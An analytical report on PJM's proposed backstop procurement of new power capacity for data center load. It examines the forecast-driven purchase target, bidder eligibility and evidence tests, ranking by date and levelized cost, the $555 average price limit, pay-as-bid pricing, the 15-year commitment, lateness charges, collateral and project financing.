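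The formal request for proposals followed on June 9, with replies due by July 21. Charles River would match the parties by location, timing, size, commercial terms and creditworthiness, according to the text published in Energy Central (2026). Charles River could also combine several plants for one large customer, or several customers for one plant. PJM already had an online board where members could post capacity for sale, but few used it, which PJM blames on the board being public.

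The service only introduces the parties to each other. PJM and Charles River do not take part in the negotiations, have not written a standard contract and can't require anyone to sign. A match does not move a project forward in the connection queue. If PJM has not yet studied a project, the developer has to commission its own analysis of what connecting would cost.

Developers can move a project from matchmaking to the auction if it has no contract. A completed offer is binding, so the developer can't withdraw it to take a better private deal. If PJM rejects the offer, the project may return to matchmaking. A project can't both sell in the auction and count as a deduction, because PJM would then be subtracting the same megawatts it was buying.

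Bidders would also have to commit before they know how much PJM will buy. Under the October schedule, bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM would set the final target on April 28. The July version had a similar four-week gap. A developer might reasonably prepare an expensive bid for a share of 6,800 MW, but a private contract looks safer if the target could be a tenth of that.

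The delay to March should make private deals more important, because data centers would have until the spring to prove their contracts. Under the July schedule, the deadline would have been October 21. PJM expected to make the first matches in August 2026, perhaps two months before that deadline, and planned to continue matching for six to nine months. It does not appear to have published how many matches it has made, or whether any have led to a signed contract.

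ElectronEconomics (2026), a newsletter on power markets, argued that the July design steers new supply into separate tracks, one of them for companies with the strongest balance sheets. The concern is fair because large technology companies can offer developers good credit and sign quickly, so they will tend to get the cheapest and most advanced projects. PJM would then buy from what remains, for data centers whose owners could not or would not sign their own contracts. The auction could therefore buy less capacity at a higher price per megawatt.

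### How forecasts drive the target

The 6,831 MW target is the difference between PJM's reliability requirement and the observed supply. PJM describes this as an observed shortfall, but the requirement is based on forecast demand in the summer of 2028. Because the target is small relative to the requirement, an error of only 1 percent in the forecast peak, which changes the requirement by about 1,560 MW, changes the target by 23 percent.

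PJM already lowered that forecast in January 2026, when it cut the expected peak for summer 2028 by 4,414 MW from the previous year's forecast, as POWER Magazine reported. It did so partly because it had vetted utilities' requests for data centers more strictly. Without that cut, and with the same offers from sellers, the July auction would have fallen almost 11,000 MW short.

There were good reasons to doubt the utilities' preliminary requests for 2028. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), the state's consumer advocate, found that they totaled 32 GW of data centers. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, building that much in PJM's territory alone would cost nearly $1 trillion, far more than the whole country was spending on data centers in a year. PJM did not accept all of the requests. Its January forecast includes 19,557 MW of large-load additions for 2028 in the areas that would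 share the backstop purchase.

By November 2026 the utilities had lowered their own forecasts. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated PJM might buy as little as 630 MW. PJM has not adopted this figure as a target. If lower forecasts alone explain the drop, the utilities must have removed about 6,600 MW from the expected 2028 peak. That is only 4 percent of PJM's total demand, but nearly three-quarters of the large-load growth on which the July shares were based.

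Two things could explain such a large revision, and it's impossible to distinguish between them from the total alone. Many of the data centers may never have been likely to open by 2028, as Maryland's advocate argued. But the utilities' incentives had also changed. They submitted the figures behind the January forecast before anyone had proposed using them to charge utilities for a backstop purchase. Under the October amendment, they must report firm growth in large loads before bidding opens, knowing that the figure will help determine their share of the cost. Developments Today's *PJM’s Latest Proposal Shows How Quickly Large-Load Growth Is Rewriting Power Planning* reports that Jefferies analysts thought utilities would probably be cautious, because their residential customers could end up paying for an excessive purchase. If a utility leaves out a data center that does open in 2028, the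 omission reduces the calculated shortfall without reducing the actual one.

Charles River Associates (2026) reviewed the data center forecasts for PJM, comparing the utilities' lists of projects with its own estimates of total demand and of the limits on how fast the industry can build. The utilities' submissions were due on September 4, and the firm was to present final results on October 14. The firm describes itself as independent of both utilities and data centers. It also runs the matchmaking and will help evaluate the bids, so PJM is relying on one consultant for almost every step that affects the quantity.

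The dispute over the forecast has spread to the next base auction. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM in November to postpone the auction planned for December until it had cut data centers from the forecast. They argued that holding the auction on schedule would threaten reliability and could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars.

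### Buying the shortfall or buying ahead

PJM expects to need far more than 6,831 MW. Its *Reliability Backstop Design Working Paper* (2026), a February draft, forecast an unprecedented need for new supply over the next decade, and its June proposal put the possible gap at 50 to 60 GW. PJM nevertheless limited the central purchase to a single year's shortfall, roughly an eighth of that gap, because it thought the auction should be a one-time safety net. Private contracts would cover further growth, and a reformed capacity market would eventually replace both.

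The strongest reason to limit the purchase is that PJM can't easily undo it. A winning plant's commitment may last until 2043, and the forecasts for 2028 have fallen twice in one year. The Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of state ratepayer representatives, objected to a PJM proposal in March because it did not protect existing customers if PJM bought too much. The group feared stranded costs, which are payments for plants that turn out not to be needed. A large central purchase could also discourage the private contracts that PJM says it prefers, since a data center owner has less reason to sign one if PJM will buy enough for everyone.

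The advocates wanted buyers to bid for the capacity they needed, and many of PJM's members came to a similar view. The Data Center Coalition (an industry group) and several utilities developed a plan that would have let load-serving entities, and possibly data centers themselves, tell PJM how much capacity to buy for them. Utility Dive reported that the members supported the plan, but PJM's board rejected it. In its July 31 letter, PJM (2026) explained that a voluntary plan could not guarantee that buyers would order enough to cover the shortfall. That objection is sound if the shortfall is real, but letting buyers order what they will pay for would be a fairly good way to find out whether the forecast is too high.

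One argument for buying ahead is that plants take years to build. Winning plants may open as late as June 2032, four summers after the one that sets the target. A gap of 50 to 60 GW that built up evenly over ten years would grow by 5 to 6 GW a year, so the full 6,831 MW would cover little more than one year of growth. If that growth arrives, buying an extra 5 GW now would mean paying for it about a year early, which would be a fairly small mistake compared with running short.

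A study for Pennsylvania's utility commission modeled a worst case in which PJM would have supply-driven outages on more than 13 days a year, against its standard of one day in ten years, according to *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026). The study assumes that data centers keep growing, and PJM would presumably act long before outages became that frequent. FERC has rejected the curtailment plan that contained one such measure, which would have made large loads without their own supply cut demand first.

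The falling forecasts are also weaker evidence against buying ahead than they first appear, because much of the missing demand was postponed by a few years. In January, PJM cut its peak demand forecast by 4,414 MW for 2028 but by only 1,630 MW for 2031, and it still expected strong long-run growth. A target based on 2028 leaves out all the postponed demand, even though many of the plants would open around 2031, when most of that demand is expected to have arrived. If PJM buys only 630 MW, it may have bought far too little for the years in which the plants will run, even if that figure is correct for 2028.

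## Which projects may bid and how winners are chosen

PJM plans to buy capacity only from new supply, because it already counted existing plants when it measured the shortfall. Under the July design, a project qualifies if it adds megawatts to the system, has no capacity commitment when bidding opens, and will be in service by June 1, 2032, along with any grid upgrades it needs. The details are in PJM's *DRAFT Manual Language for Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), dated August 10.

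### What counts as new

A power plant or battery must come with new installed capacity and with the right to deliver it to the grid. The developer can obtain new rights or take over those of a plant that had closed, or announced its closure, by April 10, 2026. A company could therefore put batteries on the site of a retiring coal plant and use the old connection. Besides entirely new plants and batteries, PJM would accept:

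- the added output from an upgrade to an existing plant (an uprate);
- a repowered plant, if its owner had closed it or announced its closure by the same April date;
- a new plant outside PJM's territory, if it has firm transmission to the border and PJM can operate it as part of its own system;
- new demand response, in which customers commit to cut their use on request;
- groups of small resources connected to local wires.

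Customer sites that have sold demand response in PJM before don't qualify unless they add generation or storage of their own. Under PJM's June proposal, *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), a data center can't sell its own flexibility in the auction either. It can only use that flexibility to reduce the amount PJM buys.

In the same proposal, PJM ruled out delayed retirements, renewed operating licenses and fuel switches. It also ruled out plants that stay open past their planned closing date under a federal emergency order or a special reliability contract. Such plants add no megawatts, though they may well be useful in 2028.

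If a developer told PJM that it would offer a project in the July 2026 base auction, the project qualifies for the backstop auction only if the developer did offer it and it failed to clear. Otherwise, a developer could have withheld a project from the base auction, making the shortfall larger, and then sold it in the backstop auction at a higher price. The base auction ran out of supply at its cap of $325 per megawatt-day, so a project that failed to clear was presumably offered above the cap.

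Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, wanted a much narrower definition. Its rival plan from June, *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), would admit only new generation and bar uprates, repowered plants, demand response and capacity that had failed to clear an earlier auction, because owners might otherwise relabel existing resources as new. That risk is real, but the monitor's definition would also exclude many of the fastest projects. The Joint Consumer Advocates, who represent state ratepayers, told FERC in their August *Protest, Motion to Reject, and Alternative Request for the Imposition of Conditions* (2026) that restarted plants, uprates and demand response may make up most of the capacity that can come online within two years.

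PJM's own rules also exclude some fast projects, because every winner must commit through May 2043. For about a fifth of the projects in Charles River Associates' spring survey, a commitment of ten years or less would have been acceptable, and another 13 percent were flexible on length.

### The evidence a bidder must show

Most of the eligible projects don't exist yet, so PJM would judge them on documents. Under the August draft, an offer that failed any of these tests would drop out before PJM looked at its price:

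| Test | What the developer must provide | What PJM does not require or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Site control | Signed leases, purchase agreements, options or easements for the whole site and its grid connection | Letters of intent are not enough |
| Construction schedule | PJM's latest connection study or, for newer projects, a report from an independent engineering firm | |
| Financing | A plan that names the sources of money, with proof of serious talks with lenders or investors | Loans need not be final |
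| Permits | A list of every permit, its status and the plan for getting it | Permits need not be issued |
| Major equipment | A schedule of orders and deliveries, with contracts or receipts for anything already on order | Letters of intent are not enough |
| Experience | One comparable project completed in the last ten years (five for storage) by the developer, an affiliate or its contractor | |
| Gas supply (gas plants only) | A notice or attestation that a pipeline expansion will provide enough capacity | A firm transportation contract is optional |

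Bidders must also post collateral. They don't need a place in PJM's connection queue, but their price must include the cost of grid upgrades, and they pay the difference if they underestimate that cost.

PJM relaxed its equipment test over the summer. In June, it wanted a signed agreement, an invoice or other proof that the developer had procured its major equipment. By August, a developer with no turbine on order could apparently pass with a credible schedule for ordering one. Turbines are among the scarcest items in the supply chain, so the June version was probably the most informative test PJM had. But there is a case for relaxing it, because a turbine reservation ties up a large deposit and many developers need a long-term contract before they can raise the money. A strict rule would have favored projects whose owners could afford to build them without the contract.

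Because the tests are pass-or-fail, a project with turbines, permits and firm gas supply gets no advantage over one that barely passes. If both developers promise to open in 2029, PJM treats the dates as equally believable.

The requirements for demand response are unusually hard to meet. A seller needs three years of experience in PJM or a similar market and binding commitments from specific sites for the full 15 years, though few businesses know how much power they will use in 2042. It must also have signed customer agreements for most of the megawatts when it makes its offer. A data center that cuts its own demand to reduce the purchase target has to commit for only about five years. PJM also warned that poor past performance would count against a demand response seller in the final selection, but the ranking at that stage depends only on date and cost, so it is unclear how past performance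 would count.

The October amendment relaxed the paperwork requirements. Under the July rules, a bidder had five calendar days to supply a missing document, but no later than the close of bidding, so a developer who filed on the last morning had only hours. PJM now plans to allow corrections after bidding closes. According to PJM Inside Lines, PJM would also require proof of site control only from projects it isn't already studying. This is presumably because the other projects proved site control when they applied to connect.

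### Earliest first, then cheapest

PJM ranks the remaining offers by date before it considers cost. In June it planned to use each project's opening date. The July rules use the first delivery year in the offer, so two plants opening a few months apart in the same delivery year compete on price. PJM puts the date first because it considers megawatts that arrive close to 2028 the most useful for easing the shortage.

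Each offer lists a price and a quantity of accredited capacity for every delivery year through 2042/2043, and the prices may vary from year to year. To compare offers, PJM reduces each one to a single number:

levelized cost = present value of (price × megawatts) ÷ present value of megawatts

The present values use a discount rate of 9.5 percent a year, PJM's estimate of what a power plant developer pays for capital after tax. A payment due next year therefore counts for about 91 percent as much as the same payment today. If the price never changes, the levelized cost equals that price.

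The discount rate matters when a bid's price changes over time. Suppose one developer asks for $400 per megawatt-day for five years and $600 for the next ten, while another asks for $600 for five years and $400 for the next ten. At a discount rate of 9.5 percent, the first five years carry 49 percent of the weight, so the levelized costs are almost the same, at $502 and $498. Over the 15 years, however, the first developer receives $2.92 million per megawatt and the second $2.56 million. For customers who discount the future at less than 9.5 percent, the second offer is better by more than the $4 gap suggests.

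The table shows how the ranking works with five invented offers and a target of 2,000 MW. All prices are constant.

| Offer | First delivery year | Accredited capacity | Levelized cost per megawatt-day | July rules | June rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uprate | 2028/2029 | 300 MW | $420 | Wins | Wins |
| B: battery | 2029/2030 | 500 MW | $540 | Wins | Wins |
| C: gas plant | 2030/2031 | 600 MW | $510 | Wins | Wins |
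| D: gas plant | 2030/2031 | 600 MW | $600 | Wins | Rejected |
| E: gas plant | 2031/2032 | 600 MW | $430 | Loses | Wins |

Under the July rules, A, B, C and D fill the target. E loses to D although it is $170 cheaper, because it would open a year later. The winners cost an average of $531. Under the June rules, PJM would have rejected D for exceeding $555, and E would have taken its place, lowering the average to $480. Once all the plants are running, the July selection costs about $37 million more a year, but customers get 600 MW one year sooner.

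PJM ranks an offer that is one delivery year earlier above a later one whether it costs $5 more or $150 more, and only the limit on average cost can keep it from being chosen. Gaining that year can be expensive, since the higher price lasts as long as the contract. A fixed penalty for each year of delay would have let PJM weigh speed against price.

PJM also accepts or rejects each offer in full. In June it said it would rather buy slightly too little than too much, and would skip offers that didn't fit. By August it had decided that the last offer could take the total over the target if that was more economical than the alternatives. If two offers tie on year and cost and PJM doesn't need both, the one submitted first wins. These rules hardly matter with a target of 6,800 MW, but they would matter a great deal if the target fell to 630 MW, the low estimate that Howland reported from Jefferies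 analysts. A single 1,000 MW gas plant would exceed that target by more than half. A few uprates and batteries with early dates could also fill it before PJM reached any large new plant.

### The $555 limit

The $555 limit is the highest price on the existing capacity market's demand curve for the 2028/2029 base auction, without the temporary collar that held the actual price to $325. PJM had first considered setting the cap at two standard deviations above the average bid. If bids averaged $500 with a standard deviation of $100, for example, that cap would have been $700, and a few very high bids would have raised it further.

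In June, PJM planned to reject any offer above $555. In the version its board approved in July, the $555 limit applies only to the average levelized cost of the winning offers, weighted by megawatts. PJM wanted to give bidders more flexibility while still limiting the total cost. The October amendment keeps the limit on the average.

With the change, low offers let PJM accept higher ones, as long as the overall average stays within the limit. In the example, A, B and C average about $501, so D could have asked for as much as $680 without pushing the overall average above $555. PJM didn't specify in the August draft which offer it would drop if the ranked list exceeded the limit.

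The limit on the average price also applies only when PJM selects projects, and the mix can change afterward. The Joint Consumer Advocates give the example of a 5,000 MW purchase at an average of exactly $555. If a 1,000 MW project priced at $400 never opens, the remaining 4,000 MW cost an average of $593.75. They put the excess at roughly $850 million over 15 years, which is the difference between the actual bill and what 4,000 MW would have cost at $555. The total bill still falls, from $2.775 million to $2.375 million a day, but customers pay more for each megawatt they get. That is still a real flaw in a limit that PJM presents as protection.

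The advocates' stronger complaint is that the top of the demand curve is a scarcity price for a single year, which customers shouldn't have to pay for 15. A developer with a guaranteed price for up to 15 years takes much less risk and should accept a lower price. PJM conceded in its filing that customers shouldn't pay more for a 15-year commitment than for a one-year one, but it applied no discount.

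The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, also proposed a price limit for its rival auction, based on the cost of a new gas turbine minus its earnings from energy and related services. It noted that this limit would be higher than its own estimate of a turbine's net cost for a single year, partly because the developer would recover its investment in 15 years instead of the usual 20. The shorter period raises the yearly payment, although a long guarantee lowers the cost of capital. The advocates are right that $555 has no proven link to what the winning projects will cost, but that doesn't prove that the correct figure is far lower, particularly for gas plants at today's construction costs. For an uprate or a restarted plant, $555 may be several times too high.

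### Whether bidders would compete on price

In the backstop auction, unlike the base auction, each winner receives the price it bid (pay-as-bid). PJM chose this because a single price is mainly useful as a signal to future investors, and this auction is supposed to happen only once. PJM also argued in its July filing that the offers vary too much in length, opening date and accreditation to share one price.

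Pay-as-bid pricing gives sellers a reason to bid above their costs. In the base auction, the owner of an uprate that needs $250 per megawatt-day can bid $250 and still receive the clearing price, so there is little reason to bid more. In the backstop auction, the same bid earns only $250, so the owner will instead try to guess the highest price that would still win. PJM acknowledges that sellers are "more likely to offer the expected clearing price" than their costs. If all sellers guess well, customers pay about as much as they would under a single price, but a seller who guesses too high can lose to a project that costs more to build.

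PJM nevertheless decided not to screen bids for market power, the ability of a seller to raise prices because it faces too little competition. It gave several reasons:

- A high bid raises the price only of the project that makes it, so a company can't hold back one project to earn more on the others.
- The $555 limit restrains bids.
- Charles River's survey found 397 potential projects, enough to force sellers to compete.
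- Nobody has to bid, so a developer who dislikes a strict cap can simply stay away.

The first reason is valid but incomplete. In the regular capacity market, the main danger is that a company with many plants will withhold one to raise the price for the rest. Pay-as-bid largely removes that incentive, but a seller with few rivals can still bid too high.

PJM ranks projects by date first, so early projects have fewer rivals than the survey suggests. The Joint Consumer Advocates point out that only about 80 of the 397 projects said they could be running by 2028/2029, and only 3 percent of all the projects were under construction. A project with an early date doesn't have to beat later ones on price. In the example, the owner of A could have bid $580 instead of $420. The same four offers would still have won, with an average of exactly $555, and the owner would have earned another $17.5 million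 a year. The owner wouldn't know the other bids in advance, and the fear of breaking the average limit might keep the price down, but this is a weak restraint on early projects, which PJM wants most.

PJM also cited a California program that buys capacity without such screening. The comparison is poor, because California used the program for unexpected needs and bought capacity for one month to one year at a time. A closer parallel is PJM's base auction, which checks new plants only loosely. PJM can reject a new plant's offer there if it exceeds 140 percent of an average price drawn from the demand curve. The advocates reply that the backstop auction has no demand curve and so lacks even this check.

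PJM's last and best reason is that it can require existing plants to sell in the base auction but can't require a developer to build. If PJM cut every bid to its own estimate of the project's cost, and the estimate was too low, the developer wouldn't build the project. To avoid this, the advocates proposed that PJM use the auction to pick projects and that the sellers then justify their costs to FERC. That would address the case of the uprate that costs $250 and bids $550, but it would leave developers without a firm price for months after winning, and the auction is meant to give lenders certainty quickly.

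The monitor's plan addresses the same problem by narrowing who can compete. It would pay all winners a single clearing price and cap every offer at the cost of a new turbine. Its definition of "new" excludes uprates, which are cheap and would earn large profits at a single price. Costs differ less among new plants alone, so a single price would leave them less excess profit. PJM admitted both cheap and expensive supply, which makes pay-as-bid more attractive, but left out the checks that would make the cheap suppliers bid low.

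FERC largely accepted the July filing in September. Its concerns centered on how PJM would divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*). The changes PJM announced in October don't include bid screening.

### Building in the wrong place

PJM ignores location when it ranks offers, although location affects how much a new plant helps. When PJM simulated its July base auction without a price cap, the price of capacity in ComEd's zone around Chicago was $222 per megawatt-day higher than in most of the region, because the zone could not import enough. In the backstop auction, a plant offered at $510 in that zone would still lose to one offered at $505 in an area with capacity to spare, if both opened in the same year.

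In addition to citing the lack of local transmission forecasts for 15 years ahead, PJM says two of its processes should get the power where it is needed. In its connection studies, it checks that a new plant can serve the region as a whole, and in its yearly transmission planning, it looks for bottlenecks as demand shifts.

The Joint Consumer Advocates answer that PJM knows where the data centers are, because it uses their locations to divide the cost. They expect customers to pay for the mismatch between plant and data center locations through new transmission lines and higher energy prices where lines are congested. They also warn that plants chosen without regard to location will later displace better-placed ones in the base auction, where winners of the emergency auction must offer their capacity at a price of zero.

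Under the monitor's plan, each new plant would have to be in the same local delivery area as the data center it serves, and its output would have to follow the data center's demand hour by hour. A solar farm would qualify only if paired with something like batteries. The plan would largely prevent plants from being built in the wrong place, but it would weaken competition by drawing fewer bidders than a regional auction. The areas in Dominion's zone account for 39 percent of the July target, and a developer with one of the few suitable sites there could bid almost any price up to the cap.

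The advocates asked PJM to prefer, but not require, projects in the zones where large loads are growing. PJM could apply that preference without knowing which lines will be full in 2042, which it rightly says nobody can predict. It already calculates local limits for each base auction, including the one for 2028/2029 that produced the shortfall. It could have used those limits to choose between offers with the same first delivery year and similar costs.

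## What the 15-year commitment requires of plant owners

A winning bidder sells capacity to PJM at the prices in its own offer. PJM pays the difference if the plant earns less than that in the regular capacity auctions, and takes back the excess if it earns more. The owner keeps the plant's energy revenue and bears most of the risk that the plant opens late, costs too much to connect or counts for fewer megawatts of capacity than expected.

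### A window that closes in May 2043

Under the July rules, the commitment runs from the 2028/2029 delivery year through 2042/2043. PJM fixed the end date, so a plant that opens later gets a shorter contract. One that opens on the last permitted day, June 1, 2032, gets 11 years.

The table shows the effect on a plant that has 500 MW of accredited capacity and earns a constant $500 per megawatt-day, or $91.25 million a year. Present values are as of the opening date and use a 9.5 percent discount rate, the rate PJM uses to compare bids.

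| First delivery year | Years of payments | Total capacity revenue | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028/2029 | 15 | $1,369 million | $714 million |
| 2030/2031 | 13 | $1,186 million | $665 million |
| 2032/2033 | 11 | $1,004 million | $607 million |

To earn the same $714 million in only 11 years, the last plant to open would have to charge about $589. The fixed end date therefore raises the price that the slowest plants to build must charge.

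The October amendment does not appear to have moved the window. PJM Inside Lines still describes commitments of up to 15 years and lists no change to the term, the lateness charge or the sellers' collateral. FERC hadn't asked for any such change. Duwve (2026), a lawyer at Troutman, reports that the commission questioned three elements of the July filing in its September order, all on the buyers' side. But the results would now come out on May 10, 2027, instead of December 2, 2026. A developer promising capacity for June 2028 would have less than 13 months to finish after learning it had won, compared with 18 under the July schedule.

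PJM doesn't adjust the price for inflation. A developer names a separate price for each year, so it can include increases in its offer, but it has to guess the inflation rate. If inflation is 2.5 percent a year, a flat $500 is worth about $354 by the final year.

The owner must also offer the committed capacity, at a price of zero, in every later PJM capacity auction for the years of its contract. It takes on the ordinary duties of a capacity seller too, including offering energy into PJM's market and paying penalties if the plant fails during a grid emergency. PJM's June proposal would excuse an owner from offering a plant that would not be physically available, but not one whose capacity the owner had sold outside the region.

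These duties could become stricter during the contract because PJM is redesigning its capacity market, and its board decided that auction winners must follow the reformed rules. A lender therefore knows the price through 2043 but not what the plant will have to do to earn it.

### Why PJM left energy out

PJM considered an "all-in" contract that would also have covered energy and ancillary services, the smaller products that keep the grid stable from minute to minute. It acknowledged that such contracts might give developers more certainty, but rejected them because they would be harder to run, would affect its other markets and could weaken owners' incentive to perform.

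Guaranteeing a plant owner's total income would weaken the incentive to run during a shortage. If the price of energy jumps to $2,000 per megawatt-hour on a freezing morning, an owner who keeps the revenue has a strong reason to run the plant, while an owner with a guaranteed income would gain nothing from the high price. PJM could have preserved much of the incentive by settling the contract against an average energy price, since a plant that ran in the expensive hours would still earn more. But this would have made the design more complex, and PJM wanted one it could run within months.

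Because the contract leaves out energy, it is much more useful to some plants than to others. A battery or a gas turbine that rarely runs depends heavily on capacity revenue. A solar farm earns most of its money from energy, and a large gas plant that runs most of the year remains exposed to the gap between gas and power prices. Owners of solar farms and large gas plants could sell their energy separately, perhaps to a technology company, but those who can get such a contract may prefer to include the capacity in it and skip PJM's auction.

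### If accreditation falls

PJM pays only for the accredited capacity a plant has in each delivery year, up to the amount in the contract. Suppose a developer builds a 100 MW eight-hour battery and commits 70 MW, based on the current accreditation factor of 70 percent. At $500 per megawatt-day, the battery earns about $12.8 million a year. If the factor went back to 62 percent, where it was a year earlier, the battery would earn $11.3 million, even though it worked as well as before.

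A cut in accreditation costs the owner more if it comes after the plant has sold its capacity for the year in a regular auction. PJM gives the example of a plant that has committed 50 MW at $250 per MW-day and sold all of it in a regular auction at $200 per MW-day, but turns out to have only 45 MW. Its income falls from $12,500 to $11,050 a day. If the owner had known before the auction, it would have offered 45 MW and earned $11,250 a day. The $200 difference is a penalty under the existing capacity market's rules. PJM does not add the backstop auction's lateness charge when a plant is open but has lost accreditation.

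PJM argues that owners should bear this risk because they can allow for it in their bids. To do so, they need forecasts that cover the whole contract. In the August 10 draft of its manual, PJM promised preliminary accreditation factors only through 2036/2037, six years before the contract ends. It extended them to 2042/2043 in the August 28 draft. The factors are still only forecasts, because a plant's accreditation depends partly on things developers don't control, such as the weather and which other plants are on the system.

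Developers may also commit more than the forecast supports. PJM caps the megawatts in an offer at the plant's installed capacity multiplied by 120 percent of the highest factor it forecasts for that type of plant. If the highest factor for the 100 MW battery were 70 percent, its owner could commit 84 MW. This is partly reasonable, because a well-run plant can earn a better rating than its class. But if the battery's rating stays at 70 percent, PJM pays for 70 MW and charges nothing for the missing 14, while all 84 count toward the purchase target. In the extreme case where every winner fell short by the same proportion, 6,800 MW of commitments would provide less than 5,700 MW of capacity.

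A sentence in the August 10 draft guarded against overcommitting by requiring the megawatts in each offer to be consistent with the plant's expected accreditation. The August 28 draft omits that sentence. Overcommitting can still cost a developer money, because the lateness charge and the collateral both depend on the committed amount, but a developer confident of opening on time has little to lose.

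### Connection costs and the queue

If grid upgrades cost more than a bid assumed, the owner pays the difference. Projects already under study can use PJM's latest estimate, but that estimate can change late in the process. Two solar developers complained to FERC in January 2026 that they could not withdraw without forfeiting their deposits, even when their share of upgrade costs jumped between PJM's last main study and the final restudy. FERC denied the complaint on May 21, according to the news site Clean Power Press (2026). A backstop winner whose upgrade costs rose this late could absorb the increase at its original price. If it withdrew, it could lose its deposit and also owe PJM for failing to open.

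For the 500 MW plant, an unexpected $50 million in upgrades would cost about $35 per megawatt-day spread over 15 years, or $41 over 11. A cautious developer will add roughly that amount to its bid, and customers will pay it whether or not the extra cost arises. Letting developers adjust their prices after the final study would avoid this padding, but it would also reward bidders who won with unrealistically low estimates. PJM's decision not to allow adjustments is therefore defensible, though it is hard on projects that PJM hasn't studied yet.

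PJM rejected the request from the White House and the governors to give winners priority in its connection studies, so winners must go through the standard process, which PJM estimates takes one to two years. A project that applied only after winning in May 2027 would get its connection agreement between mid-2028 and mid-2029 at best, leaving three to four years for construction before the final deadline. That could be enough for a battery but is tight for a large gas plant with no turbines on order.

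### The charge for opening late

If a plant isn't running when its first delivery year begins, the owner pays PJM a daily charge (formally the RBP Shortfall Charge):

lateness charge = 20% × contract price for that delivery year × committed megawatts

For the 500 MW plant, this comes to $50,000 a day, or $18.25 million a year, until the plant begins commercial operation. If the plant still hasn't opened after three delivery years, PJM cancels the commitment, and the owner loses the guaranteed price for the rest of the term. A plant due in June 2032 could open as late as spring 2035 and still receive eight full years of payments.

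PJM waives the charge for a power plant or battery that is late solely because of unfinished grid upgrades. The owner must produce test energy to prove that the plant is ready and apply for interim deliverability, which would let it sell capacity before the upgrades are complete. The waiver does not help a developer who put off ordering turbines until PJM had settled the connection costs, because that developer has no plant to test.

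The owner can also face penalties in the regular capacity market. If it sells capacity in a regular auction and has neither the plant nor replacement capacity when the year begins, it must return the auction revenue plus 20 percent of the auction price. At an auction price of $325, the 20 percent charge would cost the 500 MW plant about $11.9 million a year, bringing its total penalties to roughly $30 million. Owners can avoid the second penalty by buying replacement capacity or by getting PJM to excuse them from offering.

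### Collateral

Each bidder must post enough collateral to cover three years of lateness charges. With a constant price, the formula is:

collateral = 0.2 × offer price × committed megawatts × 365 × 3

The 500 MW plant would need $54.75 million (0.2 × $500 × 500 × 365 × 3). A gas plant of this size would cost about $1.9 billion, at $3,000 per kilowatt and PJM's average accreditation factor, so the amount needed is just under 3 percent of the plant's cost.

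PJM accepts collateral as cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the developer doesn't. The bank must be rated at least A or A2 and be based in the United States or have a branch there. Bidders post the collateral by the time they make their offers. Under the October schedule, their money or credit would be tied up for six to ten weeks before they learned the result. Losing bidders get it back. PJM holds the winners' collateral until the plant has opened and completed a one-year review, and may then reduce or return it even if the plant delivers only part of what the developer promised.

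Posting $55 million in collateral is routine for a large power company, but it may be the hardest requirement in the auction for a small developer that hasn't yet raised construction money. PJM adds up the collateral for all of a developer's projects, so offering several makes the requirement harder to meet.

### Are the penalties too light?

For a developer who intends to build, the lateness charge is the smaller part of the cost of a delay. The contract's end date is fixed, so the 500 MW plant also loses $91.25 million in guaranteed revenue for each year it is late. It can still sell capacity after 2043, but only at the market price. Such a developer already has a strong incentive to finish on time, and a heavier charge would add little to it.

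A developer who is unsure whether to build can win a commitment, wait to see what happens to turbine prices and interest rates, and walk away if they rise too much. The July rules don't appear to offer an early exit, so leaving would cost about $55 million in lateness charges plus whatever the developer had already spent. Customers would receive the charges as a credit but would not get the plant. PJM calls the auction a one-time purchase, so no second round would replace the missing capacity. Customers may also be left with the more expensive projects, as in the Joint Consumer Advocates' example of a cheap plant that never opens.

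The charge also does little to deter developers from bidding overly optimistic opening dates. Because PJM ranks bids by date first, a developer gains a lot by promising to open a year earlier than it can. At a flat price, the false promise costs the owner of the 500 MW plant $18.25 million. The owner could recover that by adding about $13 per megawatt-day to its price for the remaining 14 years.

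A developer could avoid most of that cost, because the charge follows the price for each individual year. Suppose a plant can't open before June 2030, but its owner offers capacity from 2028/2029 at $10 for the first two years and $600 for the other 13. The charge for being two years late would total $730,000, compared with $36.5 million at a flat $500. The project would also look earlier and cheaper than it was, with a levelized cost of about $468, although customers would pay $600 in every year the plant ran.

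PJM checks whether each opening date is credible, and a careful reviewer would probably notice a bid like this one, but the formulas don't prevent it. In June, PJM planned to require collateral for at least $20 per megawatt-day regardless of the bid, but it dropped that minimum in July. Basing the charge on the levelized cost of the whole offer would largely close this loophole and cost honest developers almost nothing.

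Developers would pass on a heavier charge for delay, but the effect would be small. A developer who sees a one-in-four chance of being a year late needs about $3 per megawatt-day to cover the expected cost of the present charge, and doubling the charge would add another $3. The larger problem is collateral, which would double to $109.5 million under the same formula and drive out smaller bidders. PJM could instead start with the present charge and raise it in the second and third years, when a delay is more likely to mean that the developer has stopped trying.

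### Is the contract enough to finance a plant?

The contract is far better security for a loan than anything the existing capacity market offers. A plant that sells 500 MW in a base auction at the $325 cap is guaranteed about $59 million in revenue, all in one year. At $500, the backstop contract guarantees at least ten times as much in present value, even for a plant that opens as late as the rules allow.

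The 15-year contract still doesn't cover the cost of building a large gas plant on its own. It is worth $714 million, or 37 percent of the construction cost of about $1.9 billion, and the 11-year contract is worth 32 percent. To recover the whole cost from capacity payments in 15 years, before any running costs, the owner would have to charge about $1,350 per megawatt-day, but PJM limits the average winning bid to $555. The owner has to recover the rest from energy sales and from whatever the plant earns after 2043. At the 2022 construction cost estimate of $1,100 per kilowatt, the same contract would have covered the entire cost.

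Such a plant could still be financed, because an efficient gas plant can earn a good deal from selling energy, especially if demand grows as PJM expects. But lenders have to believe in those earnings, and PJM's recent history gives them reasons for caution. After the July base auction, Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). If lenders expect another price cap or emergency purchase every few years, they will lend little against revenue that no contract guarantees.

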